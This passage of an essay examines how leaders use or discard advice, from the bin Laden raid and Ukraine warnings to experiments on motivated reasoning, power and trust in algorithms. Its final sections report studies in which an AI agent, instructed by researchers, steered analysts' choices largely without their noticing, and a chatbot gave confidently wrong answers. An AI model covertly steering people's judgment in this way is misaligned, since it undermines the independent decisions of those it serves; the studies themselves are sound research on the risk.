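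Obama had a fair reason to mark down his advisors' estimates. They were interpreting the same evidence, so averaging their answers wouldn't have corrected an error they shared. Morell had seen such an error before, and he told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons in 2002 had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in the compound. But this argument supports a figure below 80%, not 50% in particular. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay argues that Obama was accepting that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not concluding that the odds were even.

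Obama may not have needed to decide whose estimate was right. Suppose finding bin Laden was worth 10 units and raiding the wrong house would do 5 units of harm. The raid is then worthwhile if the chance that he is in the house is above one in three. Advisors who put the chance at 40% and at 95% should both have supported the raid, and only those below that threshold should have objected. With those values, Obama should have made the same choice whether he believed Morell, the team leader or himself.

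Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that a leader in his position would do better to ask how far the estimate might move with more evidence. If another month of watching could push 60% to 90% or 10%, waiting may be worth the risk that the target escapes, but if it would hardly change the estimate, the leader gains little by waiting.

Obama also chose the method of attack that would settle whether bin Laden was in the house. *U.S. Rolled Dice in bin Laden Raid* (Gorman and Entous, 2011) describes the ground raid as riskier than bombing the house from a stealth aircraft. A bomb would have endangered fewer Americans, but it might have left nobody sure who had died. The commandos found and killed bin Laden. That outcome doesn't show that 95% was a better estimate than 60%, since both advisors thought he was probably there.

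### Washington, Kyiv and the invasion of Ukraine, 2021–22

The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine are the closest case to an experiment in which several governments receive the same estimate. In the autumn of 2021, American agencies reported that Russia was preparing for a large attack. Joe Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow in November to warn Vladimir Putin against it. Biden's administration then shared its intelligence with allies, made some of it public, prepared sanctions, sent weapons to Ukraine and moved its diplomats out of Kyiv. Britain largely agreed with the American assessment.

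The French and German governments doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, complained to foreign reporters in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. Russia invaded on 24 February. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv that morning and had to leave the country by road.

The Americans were less certain than this story suggests. The Intercept (2022) wrote, citing unnamed officials, that the CIA reported in December and January that Putin had not yet decided to invade. The agencies became convinced only in February, about three months after Biden had begun to act. A French official who said in January that Putin might still hold back was therefore not contradicting the CIA, though he may have thought an attack much less likely than the Americans did.

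Biden could act on the warning because his precautions were useful even if an invasion was unlikely. Suppose he and Zelensky had agreed in January that the chance was 30%. If Washington's preparations did 1 unit of harm and would prevent 10 in a war, they were worthwhile at any chance above 10%. If open mobilisation in Ukraine did 10 units of harm and would prevent 20, it was worthwhile only above 50%. Biden would then have had reason to prepare and Zelensky reason not to mobilise openly, even though they believed the same forecast.

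Zelensky gave an explanation of this kind in August 2022, when he said that warning the public earlier would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month and that Russia would then have conquered the country in three days. He had an obvious interest in defending his decision. Still, his public calm is poor evidence of what he privately believed, and Ukraine did take some quiet precautions. In the last days before the invasion, its commanders moved aircraft and air-defence units away from their usual bases, which Stalin's commanders had largely failed to do in 1941. But Ukraine didn't start calling up reservists until two days before the attack, and Russia took the southern city of Kherson within about a week. A leader who fully accepted the forecast would probably have done more to prepare there.

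The French had a different objection. General Thierry Burkhard, their top military officer, said in March 2022 that his country's intelligence services had expected Russia to suffer monstrous losses in conquering Ukraine and thought Putin had other options. They were right about the losses but wrongly assumed that Putin expected them too.

Many European officials also remembered Iraq, when American intelligence had been confident and wrong. To protect their sources, the Americans shared conclusions more freely than evidence, so they were often asking for deference from allies who wanted to be persuaded. Biden could question the analysts and ask to see the evidence behind a report, while a minister in Berlin had to decide how far to trust another country's agencies. The accuracy of those agencies also varied by question, since they were right about Russia's plans but wrong to expect Kyiv to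 fall quickly.

Each government had its own spies and relations with Moscow, and no two saw exactly the same material, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. It does show that an advisor's record and a precise forecast are not enough to make leaders act on a warning, because every government that received the American warnings had roughly the same chance to consider both.

### Six conditions compared

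These episodes suggest six conditions that might make a leader more likely to act on an estimate:

- **Proven record:** the leader has seen the advisor get similar questions right.
- **Specific question:** the advice is precise enough for events to prove it wrong.
- **Early feedback:** the answer will come within about a month.
- **Cheap action:** following the advice takes little money, risk or political support at the outset.
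- **No public commitment:** the leader has not publicly tied herself to a policy that the advice contradicts.
- **Trusted messenger:** she trusts the person or agency that brings it.

The table applies them to these decisions and to the earlier ones. Leaders followed the estimates in the cases of Israel in 1973 and Iraq's weapons, although both estimates were wrong. The scores are rough, and another reader could reasonably change several.

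| Estimate | Proven record | Specific question | Early feedback | Cheap action | No public commitment | Trusted messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | | | | | | |
| D-Day weather, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Midway, 1942 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Bin Laden, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Ukraine (Washington), 2021–22 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
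| Israel, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq's weapons, 2002 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Set aside** | | | | | | |
| Germany's attack, 1941 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Vietnam, 1967 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iraq's aftermath, 2003 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Ukraine (Kyiv), 2022 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
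| Iran, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

As Jervis would expect, every leader who set an estimate aside had publicly committed to a policy it contradicted, and no leader who followed one had. Trust in the messenger also distinguishes the two groups fairly well, but Johnson respected Richard Helms and still kept Helms's 1967 memorandum to himself.

A proven record hardly separates the estimates leaders followed from those they discarded. Obama followed up a lead from agencies that had failed to find bin Laden for almost ten years, while most of the discarded estimates came from advisors with mixed records, much like those of Nimitz's advisors. The sacrifice required to act doesn't separate the groups either, although it may explain much of the difference between Washington and Kyiv. Specific questions and early feedback were more common among the estimates leaders followed,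 but Stalin had both in June 1941 and still dismissed the warnings.

The clean result for commitment deserves suspicion because the cases weren't chosen at random, and whoever scored them knew what the leaders did. The chance of picking exactly the five discarded estimates at random from the eleven rows is 1 in 462, but that figure doesn't account for either problem. Some of the scores are also debatable. Zelensky may have called for calm because he already doubted the warning, in which case his public position didn't cause his doubt. Johnson also ignored unwelcome estimates in 1964, when by Rovner's account he had made no firm commitment on Vietnam, so adding a row for that year would break the pattern.

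The conditions also tend to occur together. Eisenhower, Nimitz and Obama each faced a single operation that would soon show whether the advice was right, and none had to abandon a declared policy to follow it. Johnson and Bush faced long wars that they had defended in public. Commitment might explain the difference, or leaders might find it easier to use advice about an operation than about a strategy. Even if each condition had only two values, there would be 64 possible combinations, far more than eleven cases can cover.

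The conditions also don't cover whether the advice is good. Israel in 1973 is the only row that meets all six, yet General Zeira's estimate was wrong. Golda Meir couldn't see how little he had done to test it. Israel had secretly attached listening devices to Egyptian communications lines, and Arena Magazine's *Always Listening* (2026) reports that Zeira refused for some time to turn them on. He eventually allowed ten hours of listening, heard nothing unusual and had the devices switched off before the attack.

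## How do motivated reasoning and power filter advice?

Golda Meir never got to weigh what Israel's listening devices might have picked up. Advice can get lost at several points before a leader acts on it, and the leader controls most of them.

Suppose a minister has told parliament that sanctions will force a neighbouring government to negotiate by spring. An analyst in her ministry who follows the neighbour's fuel imports thinks the country can hold out for two years. His estimate has to pass five filters before it can change her policy. She must have chosen him, or someone who will pass on his view, as an advisor. She must ask a question that his estimate answers, read the answer and judge it fairly. Finally, she must use it to make her decision rather than to support one she has already made.

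If each of the five filters lets good advice through 80% of the time, and they work independently, only about a third of it gets through all five. A minister could be fairly open-minded at every stage and still lose most of the good advice available to her. If she badly wants the sanctions to work, all five filters will probably let through a smaller share of good advice.

### Wanting a conclusion is not enough

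Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to be accurate use the methods they think most appropriate, while people who want to reach a particular conclusion use the methods they think most likely to produce it. But they can reach that conclusion only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable.

Kunda thought that motives affect how people recall beliefs, form new ones and evaluate them. The minister might remember a dictator who gave in to sanctions and forget several who held out. She might take a finance minister's resignation as a sign that the regime is cracking. She might also ask whether she can trust a hostile government's import figures, a question that would not have occurred to her if the figures had shown a shortage. An honest person could defend each of these steps.

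If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning should do the most harm on strategic questions, where the evidence is thin and a plausible case is easy to build. Eisenhower would have struggled to find reasons to dismiss a storm front that all three of his forecasting teams expected. Johnson could not check in advance whether bombing would break North Vietnam's will to fight, so it was much easier for him to believe what suited him.

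Being clever may make motivated reasoning worse. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, found that people inclined to think problems through carefully were more prone to it, especially if they were strongly partisan. A minister also has staff who can build the case for the conclusion she prefers.

### Who gets to advise

Calvert used a model to show that a minister who listens mainly to the people who designed the sanctions isn't necessarily biased. But her choice of advisors still matters a great deal, because officials value a trusted person's word even when they also have measured results.

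Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, had policymakers choose between programmes that differed in their estimated effect on enrolment and in who recommended them. The policymakers would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a difference larger than most programmes' total effect on enrolment.

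Say one programme would enrol 6 more children in every hundred and another only 1 more. A policymaker with these preferences would pick the weaker programme if the local expert backed it. This may be wise, since the expert may know that the stronger programme needs teachers the district doesn't have. But it also means whoever picks the expert can have more influence on the decision than the research does.

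### What the leader asks and what she reads

The minister could ask whether the sanctions will work by spring or how to tighten them. An analyst can answer the second question honestly and usefully without mentioning the two-year estimate. If Jervis is right, leaders who have made up their minds mostly ask questions like the second.

Experiments rarely test this filter because the experimenter usually chooses the question. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) came closer by measuring how much Brazilian officials valued research findings. They recruited 764 officials, mostly mayors, through a national association of municipalities. Each official received tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and could give up some of them to learn what a study of an early childhood programme had found. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about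 $36. They gave up more for larger studies, but no more for studies from countries closer to Brazil in income.

These officials were clearly curious, at least about a subject where few of them had much to lose. A mayor might pay less to learn whether her best-known programme had failed, and might even prefer not to know.

Leaders need time as well as curiosity to learn from research. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on research about local taxes. Only 38% of those invited came, as the others had different sessions to attend and politicians to meet.

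Vivalt and Coville (2023) point out in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* that leaders in more senior positions often read no research and depend on briefings from their staff. Even a short briefing can fail, because people with more information than they can handle tend to notice the parts that fit what they already think. The minister may read a ten-page summary on the sanctions and remember the paragraph about the neighbour's falling currency.

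### How much weight she gives it

If the analyst's estimate does reach the leader, she will probably adjust her own estimate less than she should. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this *egocentric discounting*. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but few of the reasons for anyone else's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also argue that people worry more about bad advice from an average advisor than they hope for good advice, which makes it hard for such an advisor to earn a good reputation.

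Psychologists have pooled results from 129 samples with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. They moved 48% when experimenters presented the advisor as good, 37% when experimenters said nothing about the advisor's quality, and 32% when experimenters presented the advisor as poor. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

Even a weight of 48% is too low if the advisor is much more accurate than the person he advises. In the earlier example of the besieged city, the best weight on an unbiased advisor's estimate was 80%. A weight of 48% would raise the minister's typical error from 4.5 weeks to 5.7.

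The true weights may be lower still. The pooled results showed signs that some studies that found low weights were never published. Experimenters also usually count a participant who moves away from the advice as not having moved, which raises the average.

Individuals also often differ from the average. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that people tend to ignore advice, move halfway towards it or adopt it outright. If four people in ten ignore it, four move halfway and two adopt it, the average weight is 0.4, although nobody gave it that weight. The analyst may therefore face a sizeable risk that the minister ignores the advice.

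*Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people who knew more discounted advice more, which is reasonable if they know more than the advisor. It also found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion, which is harder to justify. If the minister knows how accurate and how biased the analyst tends to be, the gap between their estimates should not affect the weight she gives him, because it doesn't appear in the formula for the best weight. If she knows little about him, an estimate of two years when she expected four months is some evidence that he has made a mistake. But if he is right, she has most to learn from him when their estimates are far apart.

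### Whether power makes people listen less

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) began with a survey of 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom were still working full-time. Those who reported more power at work were more confident in their own judgment, and their colleagues rated them slightly less open to advice. The colleagues also tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders.

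A survey can't show that power was the cause, so See and colleagues tried to create a feeling of power. They asked 254 adults to guess how much money was in three jars of coins. Each participant then wrote about a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or what they had eaten over the past three days. They then saw another person's guesses, which were in fact correct to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own.

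Participants who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. The first group was more confident in its original guesses, though they were no better than anyone else's.

In another experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees and received real advice of mixed quality. Students who had recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had recalled lacking it. After hearing the advice, the high-power group's estimates were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748. If power made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that power makes final estimates less accurate.

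Writing about power for a few minutes is a poor substitute for holding office. It is also a form of *priming*, and other psychologists have often failed to reproduce priming results. Even if the effect is real, it is modest, lowering the weight given to advice from 0.26 to 0.19. A president who gave excellent advice a weight of 0.26 would already be neglecting it.

In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) reported that people who feel powerful stop distinguishing experts from novices. In one of their experiments, participants who had recalled lacking power ignored an average performer's advice on 31% of their judgments and a top performer's on 7%. Participants who had recalled having power ignored the average performer 53% of the time and the top performer 56%. Tost and colleagues argued that powerful people see an expert as a rival. When they encouraged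 participants who felt powerful to feel cooperative, those participants gave experts more weight than novices.

This result needs more caution than the others. Harvard concluded in 2023 that Francesca Gino, one of the three authors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project in which her collaborators report who gathered the data for their joint work, lists her as involved in all four experiments in this paper. Her involvement does not show that anything is wrong with the experiments, but their effects were also much larger than those See and colleagues found with nearly the same writing task. In one experiment, the weight was 0.63 among participants who felt powerless and 0.14 among those who felt powerful, a gap of 0.49. See and colleagues found gaps of 0.09 and 0.06.

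### Clear numbers that politicians dislike

Danish councils are responsible for schools, roads and care for the elderly, and their members disagree over how much of this work private companies should do. In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to test how they handled evidence on this political issue, and 954 took part.

The researchers first asked each councillor about public and private provision. Later in the survey, they showed some councillors invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools, and others similar figures on road maintenance. They then asked which provider did better. The correct answer was the provider with 84% of people satisfied, compared with 75% for the other, but the tables gave the number of people, so the councillors had to compare the proportions themselves.

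When the providers were called A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures with the providers labelled "public" and "private". Among those with the strongest views, 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures supported their side, and 38% to 61% when the figures didn't.

Kunda's account fits this well. Suppose 84 out of 100 parents are satisfied with a private school and 150 out of 200 with a public one. A councillor who dislikes private schools can stop once he notices that 150 is more than 84, because that looks like a reasonable answer. One who likes them has a motive to work out the percentages, which favour the private school by 84% to 75%.

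The political scientist David Redlawsk and his colleagues found that people defend their views against a little unwelcome information but change them when they receive enough of it. The Danish researchers expected something similar when they gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures on rehabilitation centres, all supporting the same conclusion.

The councillors' attitudes affected their answers more as they received more evidence. When the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. Most of this growth came from supporters, whose share of correct answers rose from 77% to 92%, while opponents' share barely changed. The pattern was similar when the public centre did better, but it was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that extra figures didn't help councillors who disliked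 the answer, but not that the figures made their answers less accurate.

Some of this may not be motivated reasoning. A councillor who has watched several private schools fail could sensibly doubt figures that show one doing well, although the question asked only what the figures showed. Others may have used the question to express an opinion, and might have read more carefully if a real contract had depended on their answer. Still, a similar survey of 1,006 Danish citizens found no significant difference between politicians and the public, so experience with reports and budgets did not seem to protect the councillors from misreading the figures.

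Christensen and Moynihan describe how politicians also play down the importance of information that doesn't support the conclusion they want. Politicians can do this even when the figures are too plain to misread. The minister could accept every number in the analyst's report and reply that the sanctions were never meant to affect fuel.

### Good news and weak studies

Vivalt and Coville studied the kind of people who brief ministers. They recruited government officials, aid agency staff and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Each participant said how likely various effects of a development programme were, saw a new result and then answered again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the result and its margin of error so they could compare the answers with those implied by the rules of probability.

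If we leave out bias, those rules give the same best weight as before. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points and is typically off by 2. A small pilot finds a gain of 13 points, with a typical error of 4. She should give the pilot a weight of 2²/(2² + 4²), or 0.2, and raise her estimate to 5 points. If she had instead seen a large study that found a gain of 1 point, with a typical error of 1, she should have given it a weight of 0.8 and lowered her estimate to 1.4 points.

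The participants paid too little attention to the margins of error, so they treated weak and strong studies too much alike. An official who gave both studies a weight of 0.5 would move to 8 points after the pilot and only to 2 after the large study. The participants also changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville calculated that the two biases together could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified. The participants were also overconfident, giving ranges for the true effect that were 31% narrower than they should have been.

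The government officials started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they said they were less familiar with the programmes. But the two groups' biases did not differ significantly. A leader who replaced her officials with academics would probably get more cautious starting estimates, but she shouldn't expect them to handle new results any better.

### Guiding a decision or justifying it

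A leader who takes advice seriously and one who only wants support can cite the same report in the same way. To tell them apart, we'd need to know what each would have done without the advice or with the opposite advice. Historians can only guess at this, but experimenters can compare leaders who received advice with similar leaders who didn't.

At the session for Brazilian mayors, a presenter described trials in which more people paid their taxes after receiving a reminder letter. Between 15 and 24 months later, Hjort and colleagues asked local officials whether their municipality used such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% did. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used the letters by 10 percentage points.

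Of every 100 mayors invited, 38 came, and about 4 adopted the letters because they came. If the mayors who came would otherwise have used the letters at the same rate as everyone else, about 42 of the 100 neither came nor used them, and about 22 came but didn't use them. So more of the potential benefit was lost because mayors never heard the evidence than because they heard it and didn't use the letters.

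The experiment shows that the session changed decisions, but not exactly why. The mayors may have found the trials convincing, or the session may have reminded them that unpaid taxes were a problem. Hjort and colleagues add that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. In that case, the mayors would have deferred to the presenter rather than been persuaded by the research.

Good evidence can also go unused even when nobody dislikes it. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed US cities that had run trials of their own messages to residents. Many cities never adopted the versions that worked, and the strength of the evidence barely predicted which ones they kept. Cities were much more likely to keep an improvement to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new letter. DellaVigna and his co-authors attribute this mainly to inertia,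 which would affect even a leader with no preference.

### Why the mayors listened and the councillors didn't

The Brazilian officials who learned about childhood programmes also seem to have handled evidence better than the Danish councillors. On average, their beliefs moved towards the research findings, but about a quarter of them did not change their beliefs at all. They moved further for larger studies, though probably not by as much as they should have. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that the officials favoured good news or twisted the results to fit their earlier beliefs, but the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out either.

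| Who received the evidence | Did it touch their political identity? | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish councillors | Yes | Answer a question | Many with strong views misread unwelcome figures |
| Brazilian officials, on childhood programmes | Probably not much | Answer a question | Most moved towards the research |
| Officials at development workshops | Probably not much | Answer a question | They moved too far on good news and weak studies |
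| Brazilian mayors, on reminder letters | Probably not much | Send cheap letters | Use rose by 10 points among those who attended |
| US cities, on their own trials | Probably not much | Change a routine | Many did not adopt what worked |

Political identity seems to explain most of the difference in how officials *judged* evidence. Danish parties are divided over private provision, but few politicians have a political stake in opposing reminder letters. In experiments, staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department also interpreted evidence in line with their ideology, despite their explicit mission to be impartial.

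Motivated reasoning can affect answers even on an apparently dull subject if its labels are political. The Danish councillors' attitudes affected their answers about roads as well as schools, although one of the two tests on roads fell short of statistical significance. Ordinary citizens showed the bias only for schools. The word "private" may have been enough to trigger the bias in councillors because they argue about private contractors every month.

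Whether officials *acted* seems to depend more on effort. The mayors could send letters cheaply and without admitting a mistake, while some US cities did not make even small changes that required a new routine. However, the experiments used different tasks in different countries, so identity and effort are only the most likely explanations.

The minister's position is much closer to the councillors' than to the mayors'. The analyst's estimate contradicts something she told parliament, acting on it would be politically painful, and nobody can prove before spring that he is right. None of these experiments put an official in quite that position, although public commitment best distinguished the estimates leaders discarded from those they followed. Researchers could test the effect of public commitment by giving some mayors the evidence on a policy before they announce their position and others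 the same evidence afterwards.

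## Do people give AI advice more weight than human advice?

The minister might treat the two-year estimate differently if it came from an AI instead of an analyst. Psychologists have found that people sometimes trust machines less than people and sometimes more. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants predicted how well business students would do from their application files, and could stake a bonus on a statistical model's predictions or a person's. Those who had watched the model at work were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the person, because they lost confidence in it faster when it made a mistake. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found a preference for algorithms among people who hadn't seen them make mistakes, which is compatible with the earlier result. People guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph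 moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward advice they thought came from an algorithm, but 30% if they thought the same advice came from other people. The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment.

Professionals have often overruled algorithms that were more accurate than they were. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that simple statistical rules usually predicted patients' behaviour at least as well as clinicians did, but few clinicians adopted them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested radiologists who were given an AI's assessments of chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but on average they did no better with its help, partly because they gave it too little weight. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023)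 studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better.

### What the pooled results show

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task requires attention to what is unique about their case. People therefore tend to welcome AI for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy or job interviews.

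A minister might accept or reject an AI forecast of whether sanctions will work. If she has read about the Metaculus Cup, she may accept that AI forecasts well but still believe that this dictator is unlike any other, and that a system trained on past cases can't understand him. If Qin and colleagues are right, better forecasting records will weaken doubts about AI's ability but not the belief that this case is unique.

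*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on how well people perform with AI. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, mainly in tasks where the AI was better than the person. That shouldn't happen if people use advice well. In the earlier example of the besieged city, a leader who gave the better advisor a weight of 0.8 had a typical error of 4.5 weeks, compared with 5.0 for the advisor alone. People who do worse than their AI advisor must be giving it too little weight or following it on the wrong occasions.

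### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared AI and human advice directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The experimenters described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

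Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. The cadets took it three years later, after chatbots had come into wide use. They argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. But the timing, as well as West Point, might have affected the cadets' attitude to AI advice.

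The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and doesn't explain the difference. The rates are 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets in the summary statistics, but 11.6% and 6.5% in the main analysis. The rates below come from the main analysis because only it separates them by kind of advice.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
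| Changed it after human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed it when the source was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed it when the source was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Neither the cadets nor the civilians treated AI advice much differently from human advice, and the small differences were not statistically significant. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was well tested, but testing made little difference to the civilians.

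Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would be sensible to trust a tested system more. In this experiment, however, the "tested" source was no more accurate than the other. The cadets took the description on faith, as a minister might take a supplier's assurance that its system has passed extensive trials.

#### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

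*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice despite being able to tell that it is wrong. On the easier rounds, participants could see every feature of the aircraft, so they could check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, civilians switched to its answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Both rates probably understate the danger, because some participants had already chosen the same wrong answer and couldn't switch to it.

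The cadets' greater skill might explain part of the gap. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove much of this effect, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

The paper also concludes that participants rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and did so equally often in both groups, in about 45% of trials. This result is doubtful. The number of trials implies that the 45% is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. If so, participants turned down roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Most likely, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. That is not *algorithm aversion*, which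 means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative. The experiment is therefore better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Kahn's participants always answered before they heard any advice. People who work with an AI agent often hear from it first, and their questions may have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent does the calculations and the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

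Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by giving 50 professional analysts a realistic job. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. Each analyst had data on the farms and help from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs programs.

The analysts had to make four choices to estimate the benefit, and an expert could defend either option in each. They could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating costs. They could look at how farms changed after joining, or compare members with non-members directly using statistical adjustments. They could estimate the effect on the farms that had joined or on the whole membership, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers.

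For each choice, a coin flip decided which option an analyst's agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing or hiding results, and to concede if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time. If it had had no influence, they would have matched the coin flip 50% of the time. We would expect 86% if the agent had decided 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the other 28% independently, matching by chance on half of those (72 + 14 = 86). Agreement was high on all four choices, ranging from 81% on which farms to cover to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), an account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

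#### How the agent got its way

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Forming an opinion first gave analysts only limited protection against deferring to the agent. In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent then disagreed, 60% of the analysts changed their minds, compared with 6% when it agreed. One of them had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan. When the agent recommended something different on two points, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

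Afterwards the analysts had to explain their choices without looking back at the conversation. 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had resisted at least once.

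Analysts who repeated the agent's argument may have been persuaded by it rather than deferring to it, in which case they could fairly call the conclusion their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open how many were persuaded and how many went along. Either way, the analysts heard a strong case for one side, and most would have formed the opposite opinion if the coin flip had gone the other way. This also isn't automation bias, because neither option was wrong.

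#### Why the recommendation moved less

The coin also determined whether the agent favoured expanding the service or ending it. The agent influenced the analysts much less on this question. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended expanding, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. If the agent had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant.

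By then, however, the analysts had little left to decide. The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, and each of the four earlier choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. An analyst whose estimate came out at 7% would naturally recommend expansion, whatever the agent advised. In a supplementary analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

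A manager who checked only whether the agent had pushed its conclusion would have missed most of the agent's influence. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend on choices its author barely considered.

#### The analysts who worked without AI

Eleven other analysts did the same job without AI. Reviewers who didn't know who had used AI found serious flaws in the work of 6 of the 11, compared with 3 of the 50 who had used the agent. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65.

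A gap in quality that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But 凤凰网 reports that the eleven had chosen to work without AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison still makes it hard to recommend that analysts refuse AI help to protect their independence, because they might reach their own conclusions but get the statistics wrong.

The trial has other weaknesses. It used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent also had instructions to take sides, unlike an ordinary agent. However, KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without those instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts in different ministries who used the same agent would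 therefore tend to make the same choices, and a leader could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The trial shows that the agent had a great deal of influence. But none of the analysts worked with a human colleague who secretly favoured one side, so the trial doesn't show that the agent had more influence than a confident human expert would have had.

### Puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

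Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, researchers at the Wharton School, tested how people respond when an AI gives them plainly wrong answers. Participants solved logic puzzles that suggest a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a flag and its pole together cost $110 and the pole costs $100 more than the flag, many people say the flag costs $10, although it costs $5. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the experimenters had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, always with confidence.

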